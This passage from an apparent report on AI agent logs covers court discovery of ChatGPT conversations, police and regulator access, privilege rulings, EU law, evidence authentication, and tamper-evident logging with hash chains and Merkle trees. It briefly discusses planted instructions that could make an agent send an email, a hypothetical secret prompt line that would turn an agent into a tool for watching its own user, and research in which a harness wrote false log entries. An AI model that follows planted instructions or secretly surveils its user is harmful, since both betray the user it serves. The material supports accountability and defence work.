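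Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversation logs after removing identifying details. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery* explains that even conversations that reproduced none of the articles could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. By December, OpenAI was also objecting, in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), to an order to give the same logs to authors suing in a related class action. Once a court has ordered a company to give a record to one opponent, others may find it much easier to obtain.

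Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on cases about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein considered the privacy interest weaker here because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. The court also pointed to the reduced number of conversations, the removal of identifying details and an existing order limiting who could see the material. Stein was reviewing Wang's decision for error and found it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

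Wang took into account that Anthropic had agreed to hand over five million conversations in another lawsuit. OpenAI argues in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that Anthropic's choice set no precedent.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing copyrighted books and articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that Wang put off deciding whether to punish OpenAI for its conduct over the logs.

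### What was missing from the sample

The publishers renewed their request for sanctions on 9 July 2026. Their 52-page filing, News Plaintiffs (2026), is one side's account, but it describes in unusual detail how hard it is to get a complete record from a vendor, even with a judge's help.

They allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order, including conversations already selected for the sample. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the 20 million conversations in the sample for this reason, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang spoke of an "ongoing issue about how and whether my May 13 order was complied with".

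Removing personal details caused another dispute. In December 2025, OpenAI delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, or roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January.

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about its ability to search its logs. An OpenAI witness declared in May 2025 that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for particular content. The publishers say the witness's second deposition, in April 2026, showed that OpenAI had already run such searches. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case. OpenAI also cited the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent on the process, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks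 to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

The gaps matter because OpenAI is now using the sample as evidence. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI told the court in a brief of 23 October 2026 that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations. The brief also said that the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates. The publishers want the court to forbid OpenAI from relying on the sample at all.

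If the deleted 5% had contained copied text ten times as often as the rest, an intact sample would have contained about 24 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 10), or 35 instances, which is still very few. So the replacements alone probably could not hide widespread copying. But the sample could not include conversations that OpenAI had deleted before sampling. The publishers also argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web.

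Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the court had still not ruled on fair use on 2 November. By the publishers' count, their sanctions motion followed at least fourteen other motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences. Unlike newspapers with 10.8 million works at stake, a firm that has lost 4,200 euros can't afford this much litigation.

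### How police get chats

In October 2025 Forbes reported on what it called the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI for a user's data. Investigators in a child-abuse case were looking for the administrator of several hidden websites. The suspect had described two ChatGPT prompts to an undercover agent, and the warrant asked OpenAI for information about the account behind them. The request resembles the attribution method that Chocron and colleagues propose, with the two prompts as the marker, though the investigators had identified their suspect by other means.

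OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, more than four times as many as a year earlier. That is a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected*, which summarises an August 2026 Washington Post review, also reports that the newspaper found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence in investigations never becomes public.

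Police often get the conversations from a phone they have already seized, without going to the vendor. In other cases the vendor contacts police itself. OpenAI reported a ChatGPT user in Florida to the FBI after the user repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend. The user pleaded guilty to stalking and making electronic threats, and received eight years' probation. OpenAI did not need a court order to make that disclosure. Its policy allows it to contact police when its reviewers see an imminent and credible risk to others.

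Opponents in a civil case can also seek records directly from the user. When a teenager sued several social media companies over alleged addiction and harm to mental health, the companies' lawyers obtained the teenager's ChatGPT history, including a question about a possible settlement. The teenager's lawyer said the messages did not affect the outcome.

### Is a conversation with an AI privileged?

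Privilege lets people keep certain communications, such as a client's conversations with a lawyer, out of evidence. A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan held that neither protected a criminal defendant's exchanges with a consumer AI tool. The defendant, Bradley Heppner, had used Claude to work on a possible defence, and FBI agents found the resulting documents in a search of Heppner's home.

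According to Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers*, Rakoff's *Memorandum* (2026) rejected the privilege claim because an AI tool is not a lawyer and because Heppner could not expect confidentiality when the vendor could use users' prompts and the model's answers under its privacy policy. The work product argument failed largely because Heppner's lawyers had not directed the work.

Other US courts have protected AI material in different circumstances. In 2024 a federal judge in California held that prompts written by lawyers preparing a case against OpenAI were work product, since they revealed the lawyers' thinking. On the same day as Rakoff's oral ruling, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a woman representing herself to hand over her ChatGPT material. The judge treated ChatGPT as a tool and found that using it had not disclosed the material to an opponent.

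These rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the lawyers in California and the woman in Michigan were preparing their own cases, while Heppner had lawyers and acted without them. Rakoff's reasoning about the privacy policy might not apply under a business contract that forbids training and limits staff access. But the agent still would not be a lawyer, so if the firm's manager asks it whether the bookkeeper was to blame for the wrong payment, the supplier's lawyers may one day read the answer.

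### What regulators asked for in 2026

On 14 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. The agency sought documents on security failures, privacy practices and safeguards, as well as marketing material and internal documents on how the companies describe their products' risks. It also planned to make senior executives testify, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays an Axios report based on an unnamed source. The agency uses such demands to gather evidence before deciding whether to bring a case, so receiving one does not mean that a company broke the law. The recipient can ask the agency to narrow the demand, and the agency must go to court to enforce it.

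California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes it as part of a wider inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of the company's models, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

These demands could reach material that the outside researchers at OpenAI had agreed not to examine, such as how the company handled the warnings in June. Critics of that investigation had wanted investigators with legal powers, which regulators have. But the FTC generally has to keep what it collects this way confidential, so a company harmed by an agent might never see the record, even if the regulator acts on it.

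### Demands from abroad

US authorities can demand data stored in Europe if the provider is subject to US jurisdiction. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires such a provider to produce data under its control wherever the data is stored. EU data protection law, however, restricts transfers made only because a foreign court has ordered them. The October 2025 agreement in the New York Times case shows one way to resolve such a conflict. It distinguished between chats by location, so OpenAI had to keep holding a deleted chat from Chicago, for example, but not one from Paris.

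Suppose instead that police in the firm's own European country want the vendor's log to trace whoever received the 4,200 euros. Traditionally, one government requests the log from another, which often takes months. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime therefore lets countries first ask each other to preserve the data quickly, before a 30-day deletion period runs out.

The EU has created a faster route for its own members. Under a regulation that applies from 18 August 2026, authorities in one member state can send a production order directly to a provider's representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. The authority must tell the person whose data it sought, but may delay this to protect the investigation.

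Britain gives the government a broader power than a US warrant, which normally covers particular records in a particular case. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a communications company to build or keep the ability to give access to data. This can change how a service works for everyone. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal that it exists without the minister's permission. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain after press reports that it had received such a notice.

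### How an agent's record differs from a chat

The published disputes were about what people typed and what the model replied. The 20 million conversations were consumer chats, and Heppner's documents came from exchanges with a chatbot. Wang's preservation order was more relevant to agents because it covered API customers, some of whom had presumably built them.

An agent's record also contains whatever the agent opened. To pay ten invoices, the firm's agent might read ten suppliers' bank details, a folder of correspondence and an employee's calendar. Stein gave less weight to privacy because users had chosen to share their conversations with OpenAI. That reasoning does not fit a supplier who invoiced the firm and never dealt with the agent's vendor.

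Removing personal details would also do more damage in the payment dispute. A researcher counting copied articles can work without names and phone numbers, but the firm needs to see the bank account number, which a redaction tool should remove. A court could let an independent expert compare the unredacted numbers and report only whether they match, but somebody would have to ask for this and pay for it.

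When a chat log shows that a user typed a threat, the words are the user's, provided the user controlled the account. A suspicious email from an agent may instead result from a model's mistake or a planted instruction. Prosecutors who treated the agent's words as the user's would have to rule out both, which requires the prompts and tool results as well as the email.

### Could a court order change what an agent does?

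The legal instruments described so far mostly copy or preserve existing records. An agent also has continuing access to its user's files and accounts, so investigators might want its vendor to do more, for example by secretly instructing the agent to report the user's location.

US courts can make companies help with surveillance. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers dialled from two lines. The Court relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. It stressed that the help was not burdensome. The federal wiretap law also lets judges require companies to assist with live interception while disrupting the service as little as possible.

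A 2003 case is closer to the situation of a hosted agent. The FBI had used an in-car assistance system to listen to conversations inside a vehicle. A federal appeals court ruled that the company should not have had to help, because the eavesdropping disabled the emergency service the customer was paying for. The court left open whether a company would have to help if the surveillance did not disrupt the service, and adding a line to an agent's prompt might not disrupt it.

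The law is less clear when investigators want a company to write new software. In 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a version of its phone software that would make it easier to guess the passcode on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the government dropped the request after getting into the phone without Apple's help. Another magistrate judge had refused a similar request in a drug case, and no appeals court settled the question.

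There appears to be no public ruling on whether a US court can make a vendor use a customer's agent to investigate that customer, so any account of such orders is conjecture. The closest precedent is wiretapping, which would best support an order to send investigators a live copy of the agent's traffic. An order to have the agent question its user, or use its access tokens to open files the user had never asked it to open, would be much harder to defend. A judge might see opening those files as a new search that needs its own warrant. Whether a capability notice in Britain could go this far is also untested.

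A secrecy order could stop the vendor from telling the customer about such a change. The vendor would not necessarily have to falsify a log to comply, because the log might not show the change. For example, the transcripts that Anthropic provides for Cowork sessions on employees' computers have a marker in place of the system prompt, where a hidden instruction would most likely go.

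## Can a user obtain the vendor's record and prove it is genuine?

Police with a warrant can make a vendor hand over an agent's log. The firm using the agent has to rely on its contract, data protection law or a lawsuit, and each gives it access to a different part of the record. Once the firm has the log, it may have to convince a court that the log is genuine, or that it isn't.

### Contract terms

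The easiest way to get a record is to use the product's export functions. For anything more, such as the standing instructions or the vendor's staff access logs, a customer usually needs a clause in its contract. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, writing about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, advises companies to check whether they could use their logs to reconstruct an agent's actions from prompt to outcome and distinguish them from a person's. It also suggests asking vendors whether they must notify customers of incidents that spread across a shared platform. A large customer could negotiate more, such as a promise to freeze a session's log within a day of a written request, but a small firm usually has to accept the standard terms.

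The ten invoices probably contain personal data, such as the names of suppliers' staff, which the vendor normally handles on the firm's behalf. In that case, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) says the contract must let the firm audit how the vendor handles the data, and must require the vendor to return or delete the data when the service ends. The audit right is meant for checking compliance with data protection law, so a vendor could argue, with some justification, that it does not extend to the harness version that processed the tenth invoice.

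The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets customers of cloud services export their data, but only when they are moving to another provider or to their own machines. The right covers inputs, outputs and metadata from the customer's use of the service, but not the provider's trade secrets. The Act probably covers a hosted agent sold as online software, in which case the firm could export its prompts and perhaps the agent's payment calls.

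### Personal data rights

The GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, normally free and within a month. The firm has no such right because it is a company. Its bookkeeper does, but the vendor works on the firm's behalf, so the bookkeeper would have to ask the firm, and the vendor would only have to help the firm answer. The right is much more useful to someone who uses an agent through a personal account, because the vendor then has to answer the request itself.

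Such a user may ask for the record in order to sue. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a patient could get a free first copy of dental records to prepare a claim against the dentist. In another case that year, a customer of a Finnish bank wanted to know which employees had looked up the customer's data. The Court held that the customer could learn when and why the lookups happened, but generally not who made them. By the same reasoning, an agent's user could probably find out when the vendor's staff had opened the user's chats.

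The GDPR's right to data portability also lets a person obtain, in a machine-readable format, the data they have provided. Prompts and uploaded files should qualify. It is less certain that the agent's replies do, because the model generated them.

These rights cover only personal data, which usually excludes the system prompt and the model version. The vendor can black out details about other people, which might include the payee's name. It can also object that something is a trade secret. In a 2025 case about a credit score, however, the Court of Justice ruled that a company making this objection must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

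A user can't get a copy of data the vendor has already deleted. But a user who needs data for a legal claim can write to the vendor before it is deleted and require the vendor to keep it. This gives the user something close to a legal hold without going to court.

### Discovery from the vendor

If the firm sues its vendor in a US federal court, the vendor has to produce relevant documents it controls, as long as the request is proportionate to the case. In discovery, the firm could ask for much more than an export function provides, including staff access logs, backups, the history of changes to the harness and the messages engineers sent each other after the complaint. Trade secrets rarely block discovery altogether. A judge can restrict sensitive material to the lawyers and outside experts, so the firm's expert might read the system prompt even though the firm's manager could not.

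Cost is a more serious limit. A judge is unlikely to order weeks of engineering work in a dispute about 4,200 euros, and a small-claims court may allow almost no discovery.

If the firm is instead in a dispute with its supplier, the vendor is a third party. The firm can subpoena the vendor, but the court must protect the vendor from significant expense. The email privacy law often keeps strangers from getting message contents, but it is less of an obstacle for the firm, which can consent to the disclosure of its own account.

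A firm that litigates in Europe may find it harder to get documents. Courts in many European countries order a party to produce only specific documents that the other side can identify, which is difficult when the firm does not know what the vendor logs. A US statute known as section 1782 can help by allowing US judges to order a company found in their district to produce evidence for a case abroad, though the judge can refuse. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the statute does not cover private commercial arbitration, so a firm cannot use it if its contract sends disputes to a private arbitrator in Europe.

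### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness, or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. An agent that pays supplier invoices is not on the list of high-risk systems, but the same agent would be high-risk if the firm used it to rank job applicants.

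The Act leaves the content of the log fairly open. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the purposes that logging must serve, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system after its release. They do not include settling a dispute with a customer. The Act sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, but BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company guide, presents that list as if it applied to every high-risk system.

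Providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. This applies only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, have a matching duty for the logs they control. The vendor of a hosted agent usually controls the session log, so the deployer may have little to keep. Technical documentation must be kept separately for ten years, according to the software company Flux Point Studios. Seven months after an agent rejects a job applicant, the vendor might therefore still have to keep the agent's documentation but not the record of what it did with the application.

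None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Vendors replace the models behind their agents every few months, so a hosted agent might soon lose its exemption, though a vendor could argue that a new model is not a significant design change.

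The Act's logging provisions give users no right to see the provider's logs. Where relevant, the provider's instructions must explain how a deployer can collect and interpret logs, and authorities can demand access to them. The European Union's AI Office also has the power to order companies to retain data. It supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which would include many of the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. A user can complain to the Office, which may then investigate. But the Office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act, so a user is unlikely to get the log for a lawsuit this way.

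The Act also does not require logs to be tamper-evident. Its logging article does not mention hashes, signatures or outside copies. Its cybersecurity requirements deal with unauthorised third parties, but a vendor can alter its own log without unauthorised access.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a standard format for hash-chained agent logs, but the draft expired in September 2026. It stated that Article 12 requires logging to conform to recognised standards, but Article 12 contains no such requirement. To protect privacy, the format records only a hash of the details sent to a tool. The firm could therefore see from the log that the agent made a payment call, but could not read the account number.

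### A financial rule that requires reconstruction

EU financial law is stricter. Article 72 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/565 requires investment firms to keep records in a form that lets the regulator reconstruct each key stage of processing each transaction. The regulator must be able to see any correction and what the record contained before it. It must not be possible to manipulate or alter the records in any other way.

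A broker that uses a hosted agent to place clients' orders remains responsible for its records even if a vendor stores them, so it has good reason to demand the log in its contract. But the record-keeping rule predates these agents and does not explicitly require the broker to keep the text that the model received. The broker might be able to document the client's instruction, the order and the trade, but not explain why the agent chose that order.

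An investment firm's client can get part of this record, because the firm must keep recordings and electronic communications about the client's orders for five years and provide them on request. The small firm with the missing 4,200 euros has no such right, because its vendor was paying invoices rather than providing investment services.

### Getting a log into evidence in a US court

A party that wants to use a log in court must first authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party claims. The standard is low. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, describes it as "evidence sufficient to support a finding" in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find that the document is the vendor's log of the session. The jury then decides how much to believe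 it.

An engineer can authenticate a log by testifying about where it came from. Rule 901(b)(9) also allows evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to sign a certificate instead of appearing in court. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generates, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, which the certifier normally verifies by comparing hashes.

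A Texas Law Review essay, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, examined how courts apply the rule about processes and systems. It found only nineteen relevant federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026, nearly all about data from computers, phones or similar devices. In thirteen of them, the court mentioned testimony from a knowledgeable witness as another way to authenticate the evidence. The evidence was admissible, or potentially so, in twelve cases. The sample leaves out any dispute that ended without a written opinion, so it is weak evidence of how often courts accept such records overall.

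A certificate does not always satisfy a court. A court in Mississippi found certificates for data on a UPS truck's movements insufficient because they did not address the system's accuracy. A New York court would not give blanket approval to spreadsheets of encrypted messages because the government's certificate did not establish the data's origin or reliability. A vendor that certifies only that "this is our log" could face the same objection.

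The log must also satisfy the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes out-of-court statements that a party offers as proof that they are true. The firm can do this easily when it uses the vendor's log against the vendor, because the rule does not exclude an opposing party's own statements. Courts also tend to accept documents from a party's own files as authentic when the other side uses them against that party.

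A vendor that offers the log in its own defence may also have to satisfy the hearsay rule. Many courts do not treat purely automatic entries as hearsay, because no person made a statement. For other entries, the vendor can use the business records exception. A records custodian has to testify or certify that the vendor made the record at or near the time of the event, as a regular part of its business. The opposing firm can then try to show that the source or the method of preparation makes the record untrustworthy.

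A report that the vendor writes after receiving a complaint is less likely to qualify as a business record. In 1943 the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway employee's statement about an accident as a business record because it was mainly useful for litigation, not for running the railway.

### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Suppose the vendor has an AI system read the transcript and conclude that the bookkeeper caused the mistake. That conclusion resembles an expert's opinion, but nobody can cross-examine the system. If a human expert relies on it, the expert must show that the method is reliable. It is less clear what happens if an employee with no technical knowledge prints it out. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) quotes the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who points out that no rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified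 the culprit.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap by applying the reliability test for expert testimony to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The first version was open for comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and many commenters objected that the category of "machine-generated" evidence was too broad. In May 2026 Furman's committee rewrote the rule to cover only artificial intelligence and to require an expert in all but exceptional cases, but it did not ask for approval of the new version. In June the committee above it sent the proposal back for more study, according to Proskauer.

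LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* explains that the drafters planned a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, the rule could not take effect before December 2029.

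The rule probably would not cover an ordinary log entry, since recording an account number is not an expert opinion, but it could matter for an AI analysis of the log. The draft's explanatory note suggests that judges should consider which records the AI system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output.

The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. Under it, a party challenging an item would first have to present some evidence that the item is an AI-generated fake. The other side would then have to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. The rule would not help a firm that suspected a vendor employee had edited the log by hand, because it covers only fakes made with generative AI. A firm with only a suspicion would also lack the evidence needed to bring the challenge.

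### When the vendor has lost the record

Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, applies only if the vendor already had a duty to preserve the log and failed to take reasonable steps to do so. Even then, the rule provides no remedy if a backup or another source can replace the log.

If the loss of the log harms the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the missing log. If the vendor meant to deprive the other side of the log, the judge can tell the jury that it may assume the log was unfavorable to the vendor, or decide the case against the vendor.

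Automatic deletion can lead to an adverse-inference instruction, which lets jurors infer that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to keep it. When Epic Games sued Google over its app store, many of Google's internal chats disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee changed a setting. Google left that choice to its employees even after it had a duty to preserve evidence. Judge James Donato gave the jury this instruction, and in December 2023 the jury found for Epic.

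The small firm's chance of a remedy therefore depends on when it complains. If the vendor deletes the session log on day 30 under its normal schedule and the firm first complains on day 90, the vendor has probably done nothing wrong. But if the firm complains on day 20 and the vendor lets the deletion go ahead, the firm has a good argument for a remedy.

### When the vendor's log is the only evidence

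Suppose the wrong payment had been 420,000 euros, enough to justify a lawsuit, and the firm had sued its vendor in a US federal court. The firm claims the vendor's software sent the money to the wrong account. The vendor replies that the agent found an email with new bank details and asked the bookkeeper, who approved the change. The email no longer exists. The bookkeeper remembers approving a payment but not the account number. The bank's records show where the money went, but the vendor's log is the only record of what happened before that.

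The vendor exports the log 100 days after the payment, computes its hash and certifies the copy. A year later in court, the firm's expert computes the copy's hash and gets the same value. What the match proves depends on when somebody first computed the hash and who kept it.

| First hash | What a match establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor computes it on day 100 | The copy in court is identical to the export from day 100 | Whether anyone edited the log before day 100 |
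| Vendor computes it just after the payment and keeps the only copy | The log matches the hash the vendor now presents | Whether the vendor replaced both the log and the hash |
| Vendor computes it just after the payment and immediately sends it to the firm | Nobody has changed the log since then | Whether the log was accurate and complete to begin with |

Even in the last case, the match does not prove that the email existed or that the bookkeeper saw the new account number. When Dai and colleagues made an agent's harness write false entries, the hashes still verified.

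The judge will probably admit the log, because the vendor only has to offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it authentic, and the firm has no evidence that the log is untrustworthy. At trial, the firm has to prove that the vendor more likely than not broke the contract, so the firm loses if the jury finds the two explanations equally likely. If the vendor relies on the approval as a separate defence, it may have to prove the approval, but it can use its own log to do so.

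Some invented numbers show how hard this is for the firm. Suppose the jurors initially see a 40% chance that the vendor was at fault. If the vendor was not at fault, a log like this one would exist 95% of the time. If it was at fault, the log would look like this only if someone had falsified it or a bug had corrupted it in just this way, which the jurors consider 10% likely. After seeing the log, they should put the chance of fault at (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.95), or about 7%. If the firm's expert convinces them that a false log is much easier to produce than they thought, and they raise the 10% to 60%, the chance of fault is still only about 30%.

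So the firm needs a second record that contradicts the log, because showing that the vendor could have falsified it is not enough. In discovery, the firm could ask for a backup from the week of the payment, or for the database's record of when each entry was written. It could also ask its email provider whether a message arrived at the time shown in the log. If the provider's delivery records are complete and show no such message, that is strong evidence against the vendor's explanation.

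The EU is easing this burden for some consumers. Under a new product liability directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and the loss of private data, such as family photos deleted by a hosted agent. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and companies cannot claim under it, so the firm could not use it to recover its 420,000 euros.

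## Can a log show that its keeper has altered it?

A hash that the vendor sent the small firm on the day of the 4,200 euro payment would reveal later changes to the session log. But a single hash of the whole log soon goes out of date as the log grows, and checking it takes a copy of every entry. Cryptographers have worked on better methods since the 1990s, and several recent proposals apply them to AI agents. These methods can expose a vendor's edits to someone who holds a small piece of evidence that the vendor does not control, though they cannot prevent the edits.

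### Chaining the entries

Leaving out some details of text encoding, Sharif's proposed format for agent logs links each entry to the previous one in a hash chain with this formula:

prev_hash(*N*) = SHA-256(record(*N* − 1))

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 32 bytes. The input here is the whole previous record, including its own prev_hash, so the latest hash depends on every entry in the log. The software must also put each record into a fixed layout before hashing it, because otherwise two programs could write the same fields in a different order and get different hashes.

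Suppose the model returned the correct account, ending in 4471, but a fault in the harness sent the money to an account ending in 9038. To make this look like the model's mistake, someone at the vendor changes 4471 to 9038 in the second entry. The table shows an invented hash for each entry, kept to four characters for readability.

| Entry | Original hash | After the edit | After rebuilding the chain |
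|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The harness opens the invoice | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. The model returns a payment call | b52a | 03d9 | 03d9 |
| 3. The harness sends the payment request | e6f0 | e6f0 | 84ab |
| 4. The harness reports to the user | 19c4 | 19c4 | 5e77 |

After the edit, entry 3 still contains b52a, which no longer matches entry 2. To hide this, the vendor puts 03d9 into entry 3. That changes the hash of entry 3, so the vendor has to update entry 4 as well. The rebuilt chain contains no mismatch. It now ends in 5e77 instead of 19c4, but only someone who saved 19c4 beforehand can tell.

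The prototype in *Agent Flight Recorder* took about 48 microseconds to record and chain an event on an ordinary Apple computer. At that speed, a vendor could rebuild a log of a million entries in less than a minute.

### Proving one entry among a million

A chain also makes it inconvenient to check a single entry, because the checker needs every entry between that one and the latest hash. At 512 bytes each, the size in *Agent Flight Recorder*, a million entries would take up about half a gigabyte, and much of that data could be about other people.

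A Merkle tree can reveal changes to a log. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, called the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root.

If the tree has eight entries, the vendor can prove that entry 3 is in it by supplying an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The checker hashes entry 3, combines the result with the three hashes in order and compares the outcome with the root.

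Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. The firm could give an auditor the payment entry and its proof without revealing the other entries.

A similar calculation can show that a log has only grown. Suppose the firm saved the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The vendor supplies the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. If the old root and this hash together produce the new root, the first four entries have not changed. This is called a consistency proof, and it also works for other numbers of entries.

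Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper specified both kinds of proof in Certificate Transparency, the system of public website-certificate logs that browsers now rely on. A log that outsiders can check in this way for changes to past entries is called a transparency log.

### Signing the root and sending it elsewhere

A vendor can sign each root together with the number of entries and the time, which makes it answerable for that version of the log. If the firm finds two signed roots for the same log with the same number of entries but different hashes, it can prove that the vendor produced two versions.

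A vendor that holds both the log and the signing key can edit an entry, recompute the hash tree and sign the new root. A checker who sees only the new version will find it valid.

The vendor can remove this possibility by sending its signed roots somewhere it cannot change them. Suppose it emails the firm a root every five minutes. The payment goes into the log at 10:14, and the firm receives the next root at 10:15. If the vendor later edits the payment entry, no tree containing the new version will produce the root in the firm's mailbox. The 10:10 and 10:15 roots also show that the entry went into the log between those times, whatever time the vendor wrote on it.

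The vendor could still change the entry freely before 10:15, and it could later try to disown the root. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), which proposes a format for signed agent logs, points out that a signer can always claim that someone stole the key, or dispute when the signing happened. A dated copy with an independent third party makes both excuses harder to believe.

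Akmon is a tool that packages agent sessions as signed records. Its *Trust and threat model* warns that anyone who handles a record can remove the signatures, and the rest will still pass an integrity check. Whoever checks the record must therefore require a signature and get the signer's key from another source. Even then, the signature identifies only the key, not the person who used it.

### Different histories for different readers

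A dishonest vendor can also keep two logs from the beginning. It shows the firm a log in which the model chose the account ending in 4471 and shows the firm's insurer a log in which the model chose the one ending in 9038. Each log has a valid chain, a valid tree and regular signed roots, so the firm and the insurer could each check their own log for years and find nothing wrong. Security researchers call this equivocation, or a split view.

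The two could expose the deception by comparing roots, but they may not know of each other. Witnesses can do this for them. The 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026), a proposal for public logs of agents' histories, sets out what a witness does:

1. It fetches the latest signed root and checks the signature.
2. It checks a consistency proof from the last root it saw.
3. It signs the new root itself.
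4. It publishes its signature where the log's keeper cannot write.

An honest witness will not sign two conflicting histories, so all readers who require its signature see the same history.

A witness that sees a log for the first time has no earlier root to compare with the current one, so its signature shows only that the keeper signed the current root. A vendor could deliberately cause this by renaming its log. The 1F916 Protocol Project therefore forbids verification software from treating a witness's first signature as proof of continuity.

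Another mistake is to check a log's signatures with a key taken from the log itself. A forger can invent a log, sign it with a new key and supply that key with it, and every signature will verify. Two outside reviewers examined the project's checking software within a day, and each found a different case of this mistake. The project itself then found another error, which let forged proofs pass when a tree had more than about four billion entries. It fixed these faults before releasing the August version of its proposal, but by then no outsider had rebuilt the checking software from the written specification.

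The project also claims that readers could detect a rewritten log even if every witness colluded, because the consistency proof would fail. That is true for a reader who saved an old root, but a new reader has none to test and would accept a rewritten log if all the witnesses signed it.

The firm can act as its own witness by saving the roots it receives. It can then detect later edits, but not a separate version that the vendor shows to someone else. If the vendor published a single root covering all its customers' logs, it would have to deceive many customers at once to show any of them a false version. The customers would see only hashes of one another's entries.

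### Protecting old entries from a later intruder

Publishing a root every five minutes leaves up to five minutes of entries unprotected. An intruder who breaks in at 10:14 could rewrite every entry since the 10:10 root. An older technique protects those entries too, if the logging machine was trustworthy when it wrote them.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a cheap way to do this in 1998. The machine adds a tag to each entry, which it computes from the entry and a secret key. After each entry, it derives the next key from the current one and destroys the current one:

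tag(*i*) = MAC(*K*ᵢ, entry(*i*))  
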